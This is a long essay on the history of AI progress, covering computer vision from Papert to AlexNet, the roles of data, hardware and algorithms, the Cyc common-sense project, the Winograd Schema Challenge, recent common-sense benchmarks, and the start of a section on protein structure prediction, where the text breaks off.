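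In "The Summer Vision Project", Papert wanted to build "a significant part of a visual system" in one summer, which people often exaggerate into a plan to solve vision. Even so, recognising cups and tools reliably took decades. The plan required programmers to write down what each kind of object looks like. In Papert's example, a cylinder has one smooth convex face and a second face bounded by two parallel lines and two parallel curves. That description works for a cylinder seen from a convenient angle, but a cup needs further descriptions for a hidden handle, a view from above or a shadow across the rim, and nobody could write one for every case.

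One of the programmers was Leslie Lamport, who later became famous for his work on distributed computing. In *Summer Vision Programs*, Lamport says he does not remember the document describing that summer's programs and considers it of no technical interest.

### Vision as applied mathematics

Over the next three decades many vision researchers turned to mathematics, because a photograph is a flat projection of a solid scene and it seemed natural to recover the solid shapes first and name them afterwards. In the 1970s they worked out how an image forms, and in the 1980s they brought in geometry, probability, control theory and optimisation. By the 1990s they had largely finished the geometry, and statistical methods of learning from examples were coming back.

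Some AI safety researchers have since cited this as an example of overtheorising, which means treating a problem as applied mathematics when that is an unproductive way to solve it. They compare it to taking up differential geometry to build a robot that delivers mail. Some people in the field had similar doubts at the time. A 1995 slide argued that detecting objects did not require many of the subtasks researchers thought necessary.

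The charge holds up for naming objects, since the systems that now do this well never have to reconstruct the scene explicitly. It would be unfair to the mathematics in general, which people use to work out camera positions and build three-dimensional models from photographs. It also explains only part of the delay. A researcher who gave up geometry in 1990 to work on neural networks would still have waited about twenty years for success on photographs. By 2012 the networks' main rivals also learned from examples instead of relying on geometry, but they learned from hand-designed descriptions of small image patches.

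### How a convolutional network learns

A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Take a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 and a filter with the two weights −1 and 1. At each position, the filter multiplies one pixel by −1 and its right-hand neighbour by 1, and adds the results. This gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, so the filter has marked the place where dark turns to light. It would find such an edge anywhere in the row with the same two weights. A full network works as follows:

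1. It slides many small filters across the image. Each one produces a map of where its pattern occurs.
2. It passes every value through a simple non-linear function. Without this step, any number of layers would be equivalent to one.
3. It shrinks the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that small shifts of the object matter less.
4. Further layers apply new filters to these maps and so respond to combinations of the earlier patterns.
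5. The last layers combine everything into one score for each category.

Reusing the same weights across an image greatly reduces the number a network must learn. The first layer of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 34,848 weights in total. If each of the layer's 253,440 units had its own connection to each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would need about 38 billion weights.

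The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima built an early version of this design in 1980, but without the training method that later networks used. That method is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made widely known. A unit *j* multiplies the outputs yᵢ of the units below it by weights wⱼᵢ and adds them up, so its total input is xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ. Its output is yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)), which lies between 0 and 1. If dⱼ is the desired output, the total error on an example is E = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − dⱼ)². Backpropagation then works downwards from the output and computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight:

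1. For an output unit, ∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ.
2. For the unit's total input, ∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ).
3. For each weight leading into the unit, ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ × yᵢ.
4. For a unit in the layer below, ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ × wⱼᵢ. The program can now repeat steps 2 to 4 for that layer.
5. Every weight moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the error.

Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, then through a weight of 1 to the output. The output should be 1 but is 0.65. The derivative is −0.049 for the upper weight and −0.019 for the lower one, so the program raises both, but the lower one by less. The lower weight's derivative is smaller because of the factor y(1 − y) in step 2, which is never more than ¼. In a chain of eight such units with weights of 1, the signal is at least 4⁸ = 65,536 times weaker at the bottom than at the top. This is a simple version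 of the vanishing gradient problem, which made deep networks very slow to train.

Rumelhart and colleagues tried backpropagation on toy problems. One network learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, which took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Another learned 100 facts about two family trees and then correctly completed the four facts it had not seen. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) traces earlier versions of the method to 1963 and 1976.

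In 1989 Yann LeCun trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American mail. According to the Bau Lab, a research group that studies neural networks, his design drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's biological studies of vision. So a neighbouring science, physiology, did contribute something to the solution, but long before 2012.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

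Fei-Fei Li started work on the image collection ImageNet in 2006 and introduced it in 2009, according to TechTarget's *The history of artificial intelligence*. Li thought existing collections did not capture how much things vary in appearance. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, with "dog" under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal". Online workers labelled the pictures. ImageNet grew to over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, while most labelled collections at the time held tens of thousands of images.

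The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Its main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won in 2012 with AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips made for video game graphics.

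| 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on many images from outside the contest. But a single network trained only on the contest images still beat the runner-up by 8 percentage points, so most of the lead did not depend on the extra networks and data.

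### Old ideas on new machines

AlexNet changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. A cleaner comparison came two years earlier. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked why nobody had trained a very large network of the plainest kind on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained such networks using only backpropagation, a graphics card and a constant supply of slightly distorted copies of the 60,000 training images, with no convolution or new learning method. Their best network got 35 of 10,000 test digits wrong (0.35%), compared with the previous record of 0.39%, which was set by a more complicated method.

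The graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Training the best network took 114.5 hours, and would have taken about half a year without the card. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) lowered the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks. So for digit recognition, people had the idea and enough data, but not enough computing power.

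Computers in 1989 were far too slow to train a network like AlexNet on photographs. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that the training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The two graphics cards used were about 16 times faster than a quad-core processor from the same period as the cards, which would have needed around three months at the same efficiency. A patient group could have managed that once, but developing a network takes many runs. Cireşan and colleagues put the growth in computing power per euro at 100 to 1,000 times a decade. Even at the lower rate, the same money in 1989 would have bought a machine some 40,000 times slower than the two cards, and the training would have taken about 600 years.

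Krizhevsky and colleagues found that even 1.2 million images were too few to train a network with 60 million parameters. The network overfitted, meaning it fit its training images too closely and did worse on new ones, so they had to enlarge the set with shifted and mirrored copies. A network of that size would have had little chance with only fifty thousand photographs.

AlexNet did use two new ideas. The first was the rectified linear unit, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so it does not weaken the backward signal the way older functions do. In a small four-layer test network, it reached a given error in one-sixth as many training steps. The second was dropout, which switches off half of the hidden units at random for each training example so that no unit can rely on particular others. This reduced overfitting but roughly doubled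 the number of training steps.

Both tricks partly made up for a lack of resources. On Cireşan's figures, computers become six times faster for the same money in about three or four years, so the rectified unit may have saved about that long a wait. Dropout made up for a shortage of images. This calculation is rough, and the rectified unit's sixfold speedup was measured on one small network, but it suggests that the new ideas brought the result forward by years. The lack of data and computing power had delayed it for decades. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

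Hooker calls this kind of luck the *hardware lottery*, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors are good at running long sequences of varied instructions, but neural networks mostly need huge numbers of identical multiplications, which can run in parallel. Researchers had already argued in essays published in the 1980s that neural networks would need massive parallelism. Engineers built several parallel machines, but many of these suited logic programs better than neural networks, and the chips made for neural networks never had enough buyers to survive. Graphics processors had enough buyers because of video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics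 processors.

Some observers recognized about thirty years in advance that image recognition needed a kind of machine that was not yet available, but knowing this did not help them much. The machine came as a by-product of an industry that nobody would have advised a vision researcher to join. The data, however, came from work on the problem itself, since Li's group built ImageNet specifically for image recognition. Hooker admits that it is hard to know which other ideas would have succeeded on different hardware, so nobody can say whether another approach would have solved vision sooner. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about today's chips, warning that hardware designed for transformers may lead people to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run.

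### How old the algorithms and datasets were

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suspected that image recognition was typical. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he looked up how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were for each of six well-known advances.

| Year | Advance | Key algorithm and its age | Key dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Speech recognition | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken news articles and other texts, 3 years |
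| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation, 17 years | Text from Google's web and news pages, same year |
| 2011 | Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, 20 years | Wikipedia and other texts, 1 year |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet nears human level on ImageNet | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
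| 2015 | DeepMind's program plays Atari games | Q-learning, 23 years | Collection of over fifty games, 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets under 3. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that making good ones could speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude. (GoogLeNet's near-human score applies to ordinary test images. It does not mean that such networks can resist adversarial examples.)

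No single case produces the gap, since leaving out any one of the six keeps the algorithms' average age between 16.8 and 19.8 years and the datasets' between 2 and 3.2. The problem is how Wissner-Gross chose the cases and dated their parts. All six are successes, so the sample contains no good dataset that went unused because a method was missing. The datasets' short ages are also less striking when compared with ordinary research. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that the average dataset used in a paper came out about five years before the paper did. And a company that wants the latest web pages or Wikipedia text will always have a very new dataset, whatever had been holding its work back.

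The age of each algorithm depends on which earlier method it is dated from. The table lists GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old because it is a kind of convolutional network, but GoogLeNet also used dropout, which was two years old. If the algorithm were dated by its newest important part, it would be younger than the data. The table also leaves out computing power, although the graphics processors used for the vision result had become easy to program only in 2007. Deep Blue depended at least as much on special chips that searched millions of positions a second as on its collection of games.

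Wissner-Gross also suggested that the algorithms and hardware for passing standardised exams might already exist and lack only the right data. This forecast was half right, since language models now pass such exams, but they rely on the transformer, introduced in 2017, after the essay, and train on far larger machines.

Algorithms look more important in a broader survey. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve* describes a study of 113 families of algorithms, chosen because 57 textbooks treated them as important. According to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware for problems with a million items. These algorithms are for tasks like sorting and searching, so the survey doesn't establish what limits machine learning, but its sample is much harder to bias than six famous cases. Wissner-Gross's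 table gives a reason to look for missing data when a field is stuck, but it is too weak to show that data is usually what is missing.

### Whether better algorithms need larger machines

Methods improved quickly after 2012. Hernandez and Brown calculated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved only about 11-fold over the same seven years. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites an even faster rate for computer vision, a doubling every nine months from 2012 to 2022. These figures suggest that ideas improved at least as fast as resources grew.

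Research from 2025 and 2026 complicates this. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from small networks, one at a time or all together. At that size, all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient in total. Adding other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to less than 100 times.

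They attribute the rest to scale. Suppose that the reducible part of a network's error falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, where C is the amount of computation. Ignoring constants, the old method needs C^(b/a) computation to match the new one at C, so the new method is C^(b/a − 1) times more efficient. If *a* equals *b*, the advantage is the same at every scale. If *b* is a quarter larger than *a*, the advantage grows tenfold whenever computation grows 10,000-fold.

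Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one. The smaller improvements made since 2017 did not noticeably change the exponent. If their curves are extended to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, the total gain is 3,360-fold. This includes a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers and a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of text.

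These large figures are extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study projects its results across five orders of magnitude of computation. The study also includes no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran some by training models with different combinations of designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. This supports Wissner-Gross more strongly than the six cases do, although much of the improvement in data came from cleverer ways to filter web pages, which are ideas too. Patel and Han's models were also small. They expect filtering to matter less for large models, and think new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts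 of computation usable.

If some methods help only at scale, people can easily reject them too soon. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a method may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Convolution could have been rejected this way. In 2010 Cireşan's plain networks beat the best convolutional ones on digits, and someone who looked only at digits might have concluded that convolution was no longer worth the trouble. Two years later, convolutional networks won by a wide margin on photographs. Shelved ideas are therefore worth rechecking whenever computers become much faster.

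## Common-sense reasoning and the Cyc project

Common-sense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions that people reach without effort, for instance that a sleeping person is not eating. In the Cyc project, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent about forty years having people write down everyday knowledge in a logical language. Fei-Fei Li's group helped solve image recognition with a different kind of collection, made up of millions of labelled photographs. But language models now answer most common-sense questions correctly, and their developers did not need Lenat's collection.

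### McCarthy's advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that would use logic to give machines common sense. It would solve problems by manipulating sentences in formal languages, so people could improve it by telling it facts, without rewriting its code.

McCarthy's example was a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program would have a few facts: the desk and the car are at home, the home and the airport are in the same county, and people can walk around at home and drive around the county. It should deduce from these that the man must walk to his car and drive it to the airport. Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation, heard him present the idea in 1958 and thought it half-baked.

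Nobody built the full advice taker. But a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, who worked on AI together at MIT, describes Lisp, a programming language they were developing for it and expected to have more general uses. AI researchers wrote many of their programs in Lisp for the next thirty years.

### Writing down what everybody knows

Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the circular problem he faced. A program cannot learn much by reading until it understands language, and it cannot understand language until it knows a good deal about the world. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle cases like Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. He saw no way out except to write roughly a million facts by hand. He planned for the program to know enough by then to collect further knowledge by reading and learning from the mid-1990s.

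The facts were ones that nobody bothers to state, such as "You have to be awake to eat." In simplified notation, this becomes:

For every person x and time t: Eats(x, t) → Awake(x, t)

If Cyc also contains the statement Eats(Ann, noon), it can substitute Ann for x and noon for t, and infer Awake(Ann, noon). The rule also implies that if Ann was asleep at noon, she was not eating then.

Most everyday facts have exceptions. For example, one can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Lenat's team therefore treated each assertion as true by default and attached it to one or more contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or total darkness. When assertions conflicted, Cyc compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. The team had first given every assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but such numbers become unmanageable when dozens of people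 invent them and adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule take precedence over another.

General rules saved a lot of work. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and relating them pair by pair would have taken about a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Cyc instead used one rule, that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a special case of the other, and a thousand assertions such as "surgeons are doctors".

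### What Cyc cost and what it achieved

By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc and entered about a million assertions, using some 100,000 concepts. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which comes to about $7 a rule.

These figures also offer a check on Lenat's plan. The team produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year in the first decade and about 15,000 afterwards. If Cyc had started to learn mainly by reading, the rate should have risen far more. The check is only rough, because some of the later labour presumably went into customers' projects, and Lenat considered the exact number of assertions a distraction. But Liu also concluded that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity, and that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse.

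Cyc found customers. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems and that the Cleveland Clinic tried it in medical research. A document leaked by Edward Snowden suggests that the US National Security Agency used it to look for terrorist threats in communications data. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people knew each other. It based the inference on an organisational chart showing that they had sat next to each other several years earlier.

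That is a sensible inference, but an ordinary expert system, a program that applies specialists' hand-written rules, could make it with a single rule about neighbouring desks. Cyc's known commercial uses resemble what expert systems already did, and nobody has shown that its millions of other assertions gave it an advantage. Cycorp also never published scores on the public benchmarks, so it is hard to compare Cyc with other systems.

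### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to be easy to mark and hard to pass without common sense. Its best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" becomes the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so a reader seems to need to know how objects fit into containers to tell which is meant. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in 1972. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the test's history.

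The test gives a program one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%. People score above 90%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, a pair about a racecar and a school bus fails if the changed word is "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Such pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences.

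The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a contest once, in 2016. The organisers began with 60 pronoun problems taken from published texts, which were easier to collect than matched pairs. Six systems entered, and the best, a neural network, got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge, but their designers had included only what the published examples required, and these systems did no better than chance on new problems.

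A reasoning program that Arpit Sharma wrote in 2019 helps to explain this. It solved 84.2% of the sentences when a person translated each one into logic and supplied the relevant background facts. When a program did the translation, the score fell below 50%. So the logic was good enough, but the system lacked a way to get from an English sentence to the right premises. A larger store of facts would have solved only part of that problem.

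Language models then passed the test within about two years. Researchers had also made a harder set, WinoGrande, by paying online workers to write about 44,000 sentences and filtering out those a program could answer from superficial patterns.

| Year | System | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Small language models built for the task | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | – |
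| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, trained further on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions | – | 91.3% |
| | People | about 92% | 94% |

### Passing the test without the ability

Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that it had failed as a test of common sense. People use everyday knowledge to resolve these pronouns, and the designers had assumed that a program would need it too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

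Some of the 273 sentences were also easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the question is what the owner must get "repaired". That word often occurs with "roof" but not with "tree", so a system can answer without any knowledge of storms. Other researchers found 37 such sentences. WinoGrande has the same weakness despite its filtering, and more than half of the questions left after filtering have lost their matching twin. One remaining question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, although the sentence already describes the tables as round and the tablecloths as square.

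Many of the original sentences were also on the web, so models could have been trained on them. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) cite a count that found 58% of them in one large training collection. To test whether models could handle new wording, they paraphrased 100 of the sentences and most of a WinoGrande set. The largest version of Llama 2 fell from 88% to 66% on the original challenge and from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande. Every model they tested did worse on the paraphrased WinoGrande set, and scores dropped for every kind of knowledge, whether physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal.

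Memorisation explains little of the WinoGrande result. The Pythia models showed the same gap, although none of the WinoGrande sentences were in their training data. But the paraphrases also moved the missing word to the end of the sentence, which changed how Gevers and colleagues calculated the score. They admit this could account for the drop. They also tested only older open models. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the original scores, but it can't show how much common sense the models had.

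### Mitchell's expectation and the evidence since

Mitchell (2021) argued in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that AI needed a better scientific understanding of intelligence, and that researchers would have to work more closely with the other sciences that study it. She held that common sense requires the basic knowledge infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other people, along with the ability to form abstractions and analogies. No one yet knew how to give machines this knowledge and ability. She suggested studying how young children develop them, which DARPA was already supporting.

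Mitchell had good reason to be cautious. Neural networks often got the right answers from accidental patterns in the data, which is called shortcut learning, and the Winograd results fit that description well. But she had listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than people expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. Its developers built it by training larger models on more text and then on human feedback, with little help from developmental psychology.

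How much common sense today's models show depends on how the question is asked. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, February 2026) describes a test in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Every major model tested recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question closely resembles the problem McCarthy had in mind for the advice taker.

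*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines the error by comparing the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The right answer is always to drive, so a model that treated the car as essential would give much the same answer at every distance, but none of the seven did. Asking about a car wash instead of a coffee shop shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which a short distance could still outweigh. Six of the seven preferred walking in every version of the 100-metre question.

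The models usually have the relevant knowledge. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question alone twenty times, it was wrong every time. When the instructions made it set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Telling it about the car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%. Making the model state the goal therefore helped more than giving it additional facts.

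The largest study of such errors, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. In each request, the reason it cannot work is hidden among irrelevant numbers. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. It did worst when an object lacked a necessary physical property (30%), and scored 63% both on impossible causes or bodily processes and on rules and institutions.

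These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model had already gotten wrong. They argue that the models have the necessary knowledge and fail to apply it. In some responses, a model mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway. When they asked four models only about the relevant fact in these cases, over 90% of the answers were right. But a model that mentions a problem already has some knowledge of it. They did not repeat this test for cases where a model had never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of the responses even for Claude Opus 4.7.

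Models have caught up with people on SimpleBench, a broader test with more than 200 questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. The human baseline is 83.7%. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable, scored just below it, at 81.9%. By September, according to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. The baseline is weak. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. Still, the test's designers chose questions that people find fairly easy and models find hard.

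The evidence goes against Mitchell's expectation for questions posed in words, because models became much better at answering them without the scientific understanding she thought they would need. Her view may hold up better for learning from as little experience as a child has, or for physical skill in robots.

### Common sense as a by-product

Data collected for the common-sense problem let a much smaller network than GPT-3 do well on the original challenge first, and more computing power then made that data almost unnecessary. The smaller network, RoBERTa, was trained with the help of WinoGrande, a collection that researchers made for this problem. Six months later, GPT-3 scored 88.3%, which was lower than RoBERTa's score by about five sentences out of 273. GPT-3's result looks like a by-product, because OpenAI trained it to predict text and gave it no special training on pronouns, but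 it was nearly 500 times larger than RoBERTa.

This is evidence only about the benchmark, which was a poor guide to common-sense reasoning. The ability came later and less evenly. Models in 2020 could resolve the trophy sentence but still gave many nonsensical answers to ordinary questions. Models in 2026 match people on SimpleBench but can still get a question about a car wash wrong. Most of this improvement also came from general work on language models, so it is fair to call it a by-product, as long as the solution is not dated to 2019.

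This case is weak support for working in neighbouring fields, however, because the specialists pointed to the wrong ones. Mitchell looked to the study of children, while Lenat looked to logic and deliberately avoided what he called "free-lunch" methods, including machine learning. Lenat was right that a machine needs an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, but wrong that it must have this knowledge before it could learn from text.

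Lenat correctly observed that facts such as having to be awake to eat hardly ever appear in print. But people constantly write sentences that depend on them, such as "She woke up and had breakfast." A program that learns to predict enough of these sentences can pick up the pattern without reading the rule. In 1984 neither the text nor the computing power to do this was available, so someone who wanted results then had some reason to write the rules by hand.

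### The case for explicit knowledge

Lenat's defenders reply that learned knowledge is unreliable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised Lenat in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. The two wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) shortly before Lenat's death. They argued that language models are trained to produce plausible answers, which need not be correct. A system like Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each fact came from, so a person can check it. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with formal reasoning rather than replacing them.

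Explicit rules have an advantage for some tasks. One prototype of Cyc searched personnel records for violations of common sense, such as an employee apparently hired before he was born. An explicit rule catches this error regardless of distracting detail around it. An auditor can also read the rule, whereas nobody can similarly list the facts that a language model has learned.

Later hybrid systems support part of the argument. In 2023 Liangming Pan and colleagues built Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a puzzle into formal logic and a separate program makes the deductions. Sharma's program had failed at this kind of translation. Logic-LM scored on average 18% higher than the same language models reasoning in words. Mathematicians now divide the work in a similar way on a much larger scale, using models to write proofs and programs to check them.

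But unlike everyday questions, Logic-LM's puzzles include nearly all the facts needed to solve them. If a language model translates the car wash question into logic and leaves out the fact that the car has to be there, a logic program can reason without error and still conclude that the person should walk. A store of facts like Cyc's could supply the missing premise, but a program would still have to select it from among 30 million others.

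## Protein structure prediction and the data behind it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty kinds, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to know it, for instance when they look for a drug that will stick to the protein. For about fifty years nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, until the AI laboratory DeepMind largely solved the problem in 2020 with its program AlphaFold 2. Unlike language models, which managed without Lenat's hand-written facts, AlphaFold 2 depended on data that experimenters had spent decades gathering, mostly for other reasons.

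### Too many shapes to try

Structural biologists determine the shapes of proteins by experiment, often by growing a crystal of the protein and studying how it scatters X-rays. A single structure can take months or years. After decades of this work, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, as Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021).

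In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein takes the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one. If so, a computer could in principle find the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, but not by trying every possibility. In his own Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, cited the biologist Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, as many as a chain of 300 links with ten possible positions each. A computer checking a billion billion shapes a second since the universe began would have checked only about 4 × 10³⁵. Yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. The forces between the atoms must steer the chain towards its final shape, so a good method should be able to skip nearly all the possibilities.

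The most direct approach was to simulate those forces. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons this proved hard. The simulations need too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and nobody had an accurate enough model of the physics.

### The CASP contests

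In the early 1990s several groups thought they were close to solving protein structure prediction. Some had tested their methods on proteins whose structures they already knew. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, later called this a form of scientific self-deception, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Folding into greatness*.

In 1994 the biologist John Moult and others started a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet released. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the real structures without knowing who made each prediction. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 round, recount the history of the contests in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. In the first round,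 the only reliable method was to start from the known structure of a related protein, and attempts to improve the resulting models by minimising their energy seemed to make them worse. After the second round, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Physical methods later had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not work for larger ones.

CASP's main score, introduced in the third round, is called GDT-TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and computes

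GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 70. A model with one half right and the other half swung far out of place still gets about 50, whereas its average error would make it look worthless. Lupas and colleagues regard a score of about 20 as largely random and one above 95 as equal to a model built from experimental data.

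Better tools for finding distant relatives of a protein raised the scores until about 2002. Progress then nearly stopped until 2016. The best models scored only about 40 on the hardest targets, those with no recognisable relative of known structure. Some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

### Structures, sequences and positions that change together

The Protein Data Bank and the stock of known protein sequences both kept growing during the standstill. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive where experimenters deposit the structures they determine. When DeepMind used it, it held about 170,000 structures, covering around 100,000 different proteins. Because a gene encodes the sequence of its protein, cheap gene sequencing produced enormous numbers of protein sequences, including many from organisms in soil and seawater. One of the databases DeepMind used, the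 Big Fantastic Database, contains 2.2 billion sequences.

Protein sequences are useful even when their structures are unknown, because evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape in its sequence. When two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Suppose four species have the following versions of a short protein, where each letter stands for an amino acid. K carries a positive charge and E a negative one, so they attract each other.

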